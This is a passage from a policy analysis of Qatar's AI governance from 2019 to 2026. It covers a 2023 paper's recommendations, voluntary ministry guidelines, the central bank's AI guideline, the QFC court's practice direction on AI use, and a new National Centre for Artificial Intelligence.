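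The 2023 governance paper wrongly states that the US Innovation and Competition Act "was signed into law" in June 2021 with a budget of $250 billion. The Senate passed the bill that month, but it never became law in that form. Congress put parts of it into the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Most of the online sources in the endnotes were consulted in July 2021, and the passages on ChatGPT were evidently added later, which may explain how the error survived.

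Their summary of Qatar's own strategy is also slightly off, since it includes the employment task force that is missing from the adopted text.

The account of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is sounder, though it describes the Act as a proposal, before the EU adopted it in 2024. The Act sorts AI uses by the harm they could do and bans a few outright. High-risk uses, such as those in law enforcement, education and critical infrastructure, need risk management, testing, human oversight and, in many cases, registration in a public database. For some lower-risk systems, such as chatbots, companies mainly have to tell people they are dealing with a machine. Most other uses carry no new duties. The Act's provisions have been taking effect in stages since February 2025, beginning with the bans.

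### Nine recommendations

Chauhan and colleagues combine Singapore's voluntary approach with the EU's risk classes. They recommend that Qatar:

1. write AI ethics principles consistent with its social, cultural and religious norms, and turn them into policies, rules and legal requirements by adapting foreign texts;
2. begin with soft law, in the form of national guidelines for companies that provide AI;
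3. adopt the EU's risk classes, with voluntary reporting;
4. test experimental laws in its Free Zones, business areas with their own jurisdiction;
5. give companies checklists, examples from each sector, public tests for bias, and government help in the first few years;
6. become a "living lab" where companies can use data from an unusually diverse population and get fast approval for experiments on human subjects;
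7. promote data-sharing among emerging economies, with legal and technical safeguards;
8. lead negotiations on enforcing AI laws across borders, since no country can easily punish a small company abroad;
9. keep AI systems from directly controlling critical infrastructure.

The first recommendation repeats the Blueprint's language about norms but adds a way to turn them into rules, which the Blueprint lacked. Officials would write down the principles, look for clauses in the EU's AI Act or Singapore's framework that support them, and adapt those clauses to Qatar. But the paper does not specify who would decide what a religious norm requires of a medical algorithm, for example, or which body would enforce the eventual rules.

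If a hospital bought software to rank transplant patients, for example, the hospital or its supplier would first place the software in a risk class, presumably high-risk. It would then be asked to publish an impact assessment and two "report cards", one on the model and one on the data. A good model card would have disclosed the five-year cap in Britain's liver formula, but the developers there kept the cap even after a patient group pointed out its effect. Disclosure helps only if someone has the power to act on it, and under this proposal the hospital could also decline to publish the cards.

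The Free Zones are where the authors would try binding rules. Qatar could make AI audits compulsory in one zone, see what they cost and what they find, and then extend the law to the rest of the country or drop it. This is a clever use of an existing institution, and much cheaper than getting a national law wrong. The drawback is that police forces, courts and public hospitals operate outside the zones, so the experiments would say little about the uses that worried QCAI most. The zones also exist to attract companies, which gives officials a reason to prefer lenient experiments. One of the ideas on the list, a new intellectual property right for trained models, is mostly a way to attract business. (The authors argue that neither copyright nor patent law properly covers what a model has learned from a particular set of data.)

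Another experiment is a "reference AI stack", a complete working system that the government would run with selected partners. Its three layers would be computers and storage, pretrained general-purpose models, and applications built on those models. Regulators could use it to try out safety tests, protection against theft or tampering, and watermarks for AI-generated content before asking companies to adopt them. This would give officials some first-hand knowledge of the technology.

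The last recommendation, an "AI-free moat", is the strictest. The 2023 paper argues that engineers can base guarantees about an aircraft on the laws of physics, but nobody can prove how a system that learned from data will behave in the real world. It therefore recommends that no AI system that makes decisions connect directly to the electricity or water grid, and that an expert stand between them. The software might recommend shutting down a substation, but a person would have to check the recommendation and give the command. This protection depends on how well the person checks. An operator who has approved many sound recommendations may approve the next one without much thought, and some grid faults develop too quickly for anyone to deliberate.

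The 2023 paper's moat and safety tests cover two of the themes missing from the 2019 page. However, its firmest rule on human control protects infrastructure. None of its recommendations requires a person to make the final decision about a prison sentence or a transplant, which UNESCO's principles would require.

The "living lab" is the recommendation that most needs an ethical safeguard. Most residents are foreigners, who according to QCAI live in Qatar "specifically on the basis of employment". A worker whose right to stay depends on a job may not feel free to refuse an experiment, particularly if the employer is involved. The paper promises vigorous enforcement of rules in the lab but does not discuss consent.

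### Is soft law enough?

The case for soft law is that nobody yet knows which rules work. Chauhan and colleagues argue that with guidelines, companies would know in advance what to expect and the government could drop requirements that prove unrealistic. The technology also changes faster than legislation, and their own paper was partly out of date when it appeared. They do not mention that Qatar is a small market that buys most of its AI from abroad, which is another reason for caution because a foreign supplier facing expensive local rules might not sell there.

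The main objection to voluntary rules is that they bind only the companies that choose to follow them. A careful company will pay to publish its report cards while a careless competitor saves the money, even though the careless company's customers most need protection. The paper more or less concedes this when it describes new laws and regulations as the "only mechanism to mandate and enforce" transparency and human control. It responds by treating soft law as a first stage. The EU's history lends this approach some support, since the EU had voluntary guidelines in 2019 and a self-assessment checklist in 2020 before the Commission proposed binding law in 2021.

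Soft law therefore seems reasonable for low-risk uses, and as practice for regulating the rest. It is a poor fit for policing or medicine, where the person harmed usually did not choose the system and cannot switch to another. The 2023 paper notes that the US government uses its purchasing power to demand responsible AI from suppliers, and that Gulf governments are large users of the technology. As a middle course, Qatar could make its guidelines a condition of public contracts, which would bind many suppliers without a general AI law, but this is not among the paper's nine recommendations. The paper also sets no date or test for moving from voluntary rules to binding ones, so the voluntary stage could easily become permanent.

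## Qatar's guidelines and institutions, 2024 to 2026

Qatar's national guidelines on AI are still voluntary, three years after Chauhan and colleagues recommended starting with soft law. The central bank and a commercial court in Doha have set stricter rules, but both have narrow jurisdictions. An organisation's duties to the people affected by its AI therefore depend mostly on which body supervises the organisation, and much less on how much harm the AI's decisions could do.

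### Security advice and a rulebook for banks

The National Cyber Security Agency, which also enforces the 2016 data law, acted first. On 19 February 2024 it launched guidelines on adopting AI securely, a 36-page book in Arabic and English. *NCSA launches guidelines for secure adoption and use of AI* (Ataullah, 2024) reports that the agency organised the book around people, processes and technology, and followed the life cycle of an AI system. The guidelines are non-binding and are meant for any organisation that adopts AI. Mondaq (2024), a legal news service, notes that organisations may choose the controls that suit them. Mondaq's short notice is about security and does not mention explainability, fairness or Qatari norms.

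The Qatar Central Bank issued its Artificial Intelligence Guideline on 4 September 2024. *Qatar Central Bank issues guidelines to ensure ethical use of AI*, a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, says the guideline requires firms to have an AI strategy, a procedure for human oversight of every AI system, and a register of all the systems they use. Firms must report on those systems to the central bank every year. A firm's board and senior managers are accountable for what its AI decides, so they cannot blame the software or its supplier.

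Pinsent Masons says that firms also need the bank's approval before they launch any new AI system, and that for a high-risk system they need it before they sign the contract to buy it. Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *Implemented Artificial Intelligence Guideline on Regulating the use of Artificial Intelligence*, mentions approval only for high-risk systems, so it is less certain how the rule applies to ordinary ones. Before approving a system, the bank may send it to a sandbox for more testing. The guideline covers AI that a firm buys or outsources as well as AI it builds.

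On explainability, firms must tell customers when they are dealing with an AI system, how AI is involved in a decision, and how the decision may affect them. The central bank lists bias, discrimination and threats to privacy among the risks of AI. Pinsent Masons advises reading the guideline together with the data law. Its summary of the guideline does not mention local values.

Consent is probably the weakest protection. Firms must get customers to accept the risks of AI before providing a service. But a customer who needs a loan will usually sign, particularly if other banks use similar software, and signing does not make the software fairer.

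The central bank's AI guideline is the closest Qatar has come to the risk-based classification that the 2023 governance paper recommended, but it covers only finance. In Qatar News Agency's *Qatar Central Bank Issues Artificial Intelligence Guideline* (2024), the bank linked the guideline to its own strategies for the financial sector and financial technology and did not present it as part of the national AI strategy. The markets regulator has also drafted AI rules, which Mondaq's *The Qatar Financial Markets Authority Announces Draft Regulations on Artificial Intelligence Use* links to the regulator's strategic plan for 2023 to 2027.

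### The ministry's two guidelines

The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT) has come closest to writing the framework that QCAI asked for in 2019. By late May 2025 it had published two sets of ethical principles and guidelines, according to Qatar News Agency's *MCIT Outlines Efforts to Establish Regulatory, Ethical Frameworks for AI Use*. One is for organisations that develop or deploy AI systems. The other is for everyone who uses AI systems, including companies, government bodies, students and the general public, according to GCC LexAI's *AI Guidelines En* (2025), a machine-generated summary in a database of Gulf regulations.

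Neither document is law. MCIT's *Guidelines* page is separate from its page of laws, and the law firm Al Ansari describes the developer document as "currently non-binding". In Al Ansari Associate's *Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Qatar*, the firm lists these core principles:

- human oversight and accountability;
- transparency and explainability;
- fairness and non-discrimination;
- privacy protection;
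- robustness, security and resilience;
- risk management throughout the life of a system;
- attention to environmental and social effects.

This list is much fuller than the one on the Blueprint's ethics page. Its principles now include human oversight and robustness, both missing in 2019, as well as accountability and fairness. The list is also conventional, and a developer who already follows the OECD or UNESCO text would find little in it to object to. Hassan Jassim Al Sayed, who chairs the AI Committee, named both texts as models for balanced policy, according to Qatar News Agency's *Communications Ministry Highlights Best Ethical Standards for Using Technology*.

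QCAI wanted guidance on how much explanation different types of decisions require, but the ministry's guidelines seem to stop short of that. GCC LexAI's *AI Guidelines Developers EN* (2025), another machine-generated summary, says that developers should adapt the guidelines to their own situations. The developer of a liver-ranking system would then decide how much explanation a patient needs. The developer knows the system best but also has the most to lose from a candid explanation.

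The ministry presents its principles as respecting "the cultural and human values of Qatari society". According to GCC LexAI's summary, developers should build systems that respect "local values and cultural norms" and also adhere to international standards such as those of UNESCO and the OECD. The 2019 page has almost exactly the same two requirements, and raises the same difficulty about what to do when they conflict. Al Ansari's list of core principles has no separate entry for local values.

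A developer cannot test software against a phrase like "local values" until someone says what it requires. It would not be hard to write some requirements that a developer could test. For example:

- a public-service chatbot should answer as accurately in Gulf Arabic as in English;
- a diagnostic tool should miss no more illnesses among patients in Doha than among the patients it was trained on;
- a general-purpose assistant should refer requests for religious rulings to a qualified scholar.

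The first two can be measured, and the second would address the concern in the 2023 governance paper about unrepresentative medical data. The third needs a decision by religious authorities before engineers can implement it. Such a list would leave out much of what people mean by values, but a hospital could at least include it in a contract.

The guidelines may still influence companies. Al Ansari says that organisations increasingly treat them as a benchmark and that they may later become the basis of legal duties, which gives cautious companies a reason to comply early. Chadi Aoun, who teaches information systems at Carnegie Mellon University in Qatar, told The Peninsula that the ministry's principles take a "do no harm" approach. The guidelines themselves set no penalty for companies that cause harm.

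### A draft policy and a debate about legislation

Officials have not rushed to replace guidance with law. Khalid Al Hashmi, an adviser to the minister, told a conference in Doha in December 2025 that the aim was to adapt existing frameworks to AI, not to add regulations. But Qatar News Agency's *World Summit AI* (2025) also reports that he wanted independent review of AI systems and ways for users to contest decisions based on AI. Both would improve on the 2019 page, but his speech did not create a right to either.

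That month the ministry asked the public to comment on six draft digital policies, including a National Artificial Intelligence Policy. Johnson (2025), in *MCIT unveils national policies to advance digital economy*, lists the AI policy's five pillars as digital infrastructure, data, human capabilities, institutional capabilities and AI governance. The policy's stated aim includes ethics, and governance now has its own pillar, but most of the pillars are about capacity, as in the Blueprint.

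The policy could still change more than the ministry's guidelines did. According to GCC LexAI's *FINAL National AI Policy Executive Summary EN* (2025), it would introduce risk-based classification and require transparency about AI decisions, for public bodies as well as companies. The policy excludes institutions dealing with national security, according to the same summary. That would exempt warfare, one of the four areas QCAI called sensitive, and perhaps some police work. The 2016 data law already has a broad security exemption, so the people with the least protection under that law would gain little from the policy.

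It is unclear whether the government has adopted the policy. MCIT lists it as "Upcoming" on an undated page of its website. But *Qatar's Shura Council mulls next steps for future AI legislation*, an article in the trade newsletter Middle East AI News, treated a brief published in September 2025 as the national policy. The article followed a debate on 27 April 2026 in the Shura Council, Qatar's legislative assembly, and reported that nobody had yet proposed a draft law on AI.

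Council members raised biased algorithms, privacy, intellectual property and dependence on foreign technology. They also asked who should be legally liable when AI causes harm, a question the Blueprint's ethics page omits. The Shura Council (2026) recorded broad agreement that regulation should be proportionate to risk and suit the national context, and sent the matter to its committee on health, public services and the environment for a report. Qatar's parliament is now discussing AI law, which it was not doing in 2019, but a statute is still several steps away.

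### AI in one commercial court

The Qatar Financial Centre (QFC) is a business jurisdiction with its own commercial law. Its court, also known as the Qatar International Court, has gone further than the ministry. In November 2025 the court's president found a lawyer in contempt for deliberately trying to mislead the court. According to the QFC Court, the president stressed in the judgment that lawyers must verify the authorities they cite, and warned against relying uncritically on generative AI. The president imposed no additional sanction. The court was already preparing general rules at the time.

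It issued them on 6 January 2026. The QFC Court's *Practice Direction on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) welcomes AI as a way to reduce the cost of litigation, but makes lawyers and litigants responsible for whatever they submit. They must check every citation against a primary source or a recognised legal database. They may not use AI to generate evidence, and must disclose any visual or audio evidence that AI has created or enhanced. They must also keep confidential material out of AI tools that are not private and secure.

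The QFC Court does not require people to disclose in advance that they used AI to help write a document. If the court asks, however, the person who filed the document must identify the AI-generated parts and explain how they checked them, in a sworn statement if necessary. A companion document, the court's *Practice Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), therefore advises lawyers to keep records of their checks. The court can disregard a misleading document, order the offender to pay costs, refer a lawyer to a professional regulator or, in serious cases, begin contempt proceedings.

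Neither document discusses bias or cultural norms. But the directive does raise a concern about local context, warning that AI tools confuse jurisdictions and may cite irrelevant foreign law. A lawyer can check whether a cited case exists and applies in the QFC.

The directive covers only the QFC's civil and commercial court and its regulatory tribunal, and applies to the people who appear before them, not to the judges. When QCAI listed courts among the sensitive areas in 2019, the harder question was whether AI should help decide cases or sentences. The directive does not address that question, even for the QFC, and does not cover Qatar's criminal courts.

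### A loan, a liver and a legal filing

Suppose that a bank uses AI to assess a loan application from a woman in Doha and refuses it. The same year, a hospital uses AI to rank patients for a liver transplant and puts her near the bottom. Then a former business partner sues her in the QFC court using a document that AI drafted.

The bank should have told her beforehand that AI was involved and how it might affect her, and obtained her consent. Under the data law, she can ask for the information the bank holds about her and have mistakes corrected. The data regulator's guidelines call for a person to review a decision made by a machine alone if she objects to it. But Pinsent Masons does not list any duty to tell her why the bank refused her application. A specific reason, such as the software counting a debt she had already repaid, would be more useful to her than knowing that software assessed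 her income and debts.

At the hospital she has the same rights over her data, and the ministry's guidelines call for explainability and human oversight. None of the documents described above is specifically for hospitals, though. She could ask which outcome the software predicts and over how many years, the details that mattered in Britain's liver scheme, but the guidelines are voluntary and would not oblige the hospital to answer.

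In the lawsuit, she can ask the judge to make her opponent identify the AI-written passages and explain how he checked them. If he has invented a precedent, the court will disregard the submission and may punish him. This is the strongest of the three protections, although it requires him to explain how he checked the output rather than why the model produced it. That is sensible for a legal document because anyone can look up a citation, but a patient has no similar way to check whether she deserved a higher place in the queue.

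Qatar now asks for different explanations in different settings, as the Blueprint proposed, but the differences depend on which regulator is responsible. Voluntary guidelines cover a ranking that could lead to someone's death, while a doubtful footnote can lead to a finding of contempt of court. There is a reasonable case for leaving details to specialists, since a central bank understands lending better than a technology ministry does. But this works only if every sensitive field has a specialist regulator that writes rules, or if a national minimum covers the fields that don't. The draft policy's risk classes could supply that minimum if the government gave them legal force.

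### The National Centre for Artificial Intelligence

On 19 October 2026 the Emir ratified Cabinet Decision No. 34 of 2026, which reorganised parts of the ministry and created a National Centre for Artificial Intelligence that might do this work. The Cabinet had approved the idea at an earlier meeting, as reported in Gulf Times' *Qatar to set up national AI centre*. The centre has three departments and reports directly to the minister, Mohammed bin Ali Al Mannai, according to Gulf Times' *MCIT to reorganise structure* (2026).

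The fullest account of its duties is in Arabic, in Al-Arab's *«الاتصالات»: إنشاء المركز الوطني للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). The centre will:

- prepare the national AI strategy and follow its implementation;
- develop regulatory frameworks and policies;
- help organisations to adopt AI and make more use of data;
- develop AI platforms and applications, and provide technical support;
- carry out research and build partnerships with government, business and universities.

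The centre will help write the rules and promote the technology, and more of the tasks listed by Al-Arab concern promotion. The minister told the newspaper that he expected the centre to unify the state's work on AI, speed up adoption and strengthen Qatar's position among leading digital economies. The list includes no power to inspect a system, hear a complaint or fine anyone, so on this evidence the centre is a policy and development unit inside a ministry rather than Qatar's AI regulator.

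Combining the two jobs has some advantages. Officials who build AI systems will learn where those systems fail, and a small country may not have enough specialists for two separate bodies. But the centre will face an awkward choice whenever a safeguard would slow a project it has supported. A separate body to hear complaints would reduce the problem.

The centre's first listed duty is to prepare the national strategy, so it may well replace the 2019 Blueprint. This duty overlaps with the work of the AI Committee, which is responsible for carrying out the national strategy. It is not yet clear how the two bodies will divide the work.

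The data regulator, the National Cyber Security Agency, currently has the clearest power over AI outside finance and the QFC. Al Ansari points out that the 2016 law applies whenever an AI system processes personal data, so a developer must have a lawful basis for using the data, notify people, keep the data secure and observe limits on sending it abroad. The agency can order a company to correct the way it handles data, and has done so several times since December 2024. It has much less power over a system that uses data lawfully but treats people unfairly.

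### Leadership abroad

The Blueprint presents an ethics framework as a way to help make Qatar "a leading proponent of AI", and Qatar has pursued this aim more visibly than most of the pillar's others. On 28 May 2025, Qatar's National Human Rights Committee adopted a Doha Declaration on AI and human rights in collaboration with United Nations bodies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Human Rights Commission adopted Doha Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*.

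In July 2026 Al Mannai announced a Global Alliance for AI Ethics at the UN Global Dialogue, a meeting on AI governance. Qatar News Agency's *GAAIE a Qatari Initiative to Promote Global Digital Governance* describes it as an attempt to build an international framework for cooperation between governments, universities, companies and international organisations, based on justice, transparency and accountability. The alliance's importance will depend on who joins and whether members agree to anything specific. Qatar would also be a more persuasive sponsor if patients in Doha could demand the accountability its minister recommends to other countries.

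### The four recommendations in December 2026

Much of what the ethics pillar asked for now exists in some form, but the pillar did not necessarily cause it. The central bank cited its own strategies, and the QFC court cited its rules of procedure. The best documented connection is the AI Committee. Qatar's Ministry of Communications and Information Technology says that the committee's duties include implementing the 2019 strategy and that its competencies include formulating guidelines for ethical AI. The ministry also publishes the two guidelines beside the strategy, so it probably saw them as part of the same programme, but this does not establish that anyone wrote them to fulfil the four recommendations.

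| Recommendation by Qatar Center for Artificial Intelligence | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on explainability for different types of decisions | A voluntary national principle; disclosure duties for financial firms; a duty to explain checks on AI-drafted filings in the QFC court | A national scale that matches the explanation to the stakes |
| Privacy protection that builds on existing guidelines | The 2016 law, newer guidelines on automated decisions, and binding orders since December 2024 | A right in the statute to human review; reported fines |
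| A national framework for AI ethics and governance | Two voluntary ministry guidelines, a draft policy of unclear status, and a National Centre for AI | An AI law, an independent regulator, and rules for AI in policing and warfare |
| Consistency with Qatari norms and international guidelines | References to local values and to UNESCO and OECD standards in the ministry's guidelines | Norms specific enough to test, and a way to settle conflicts between the two |
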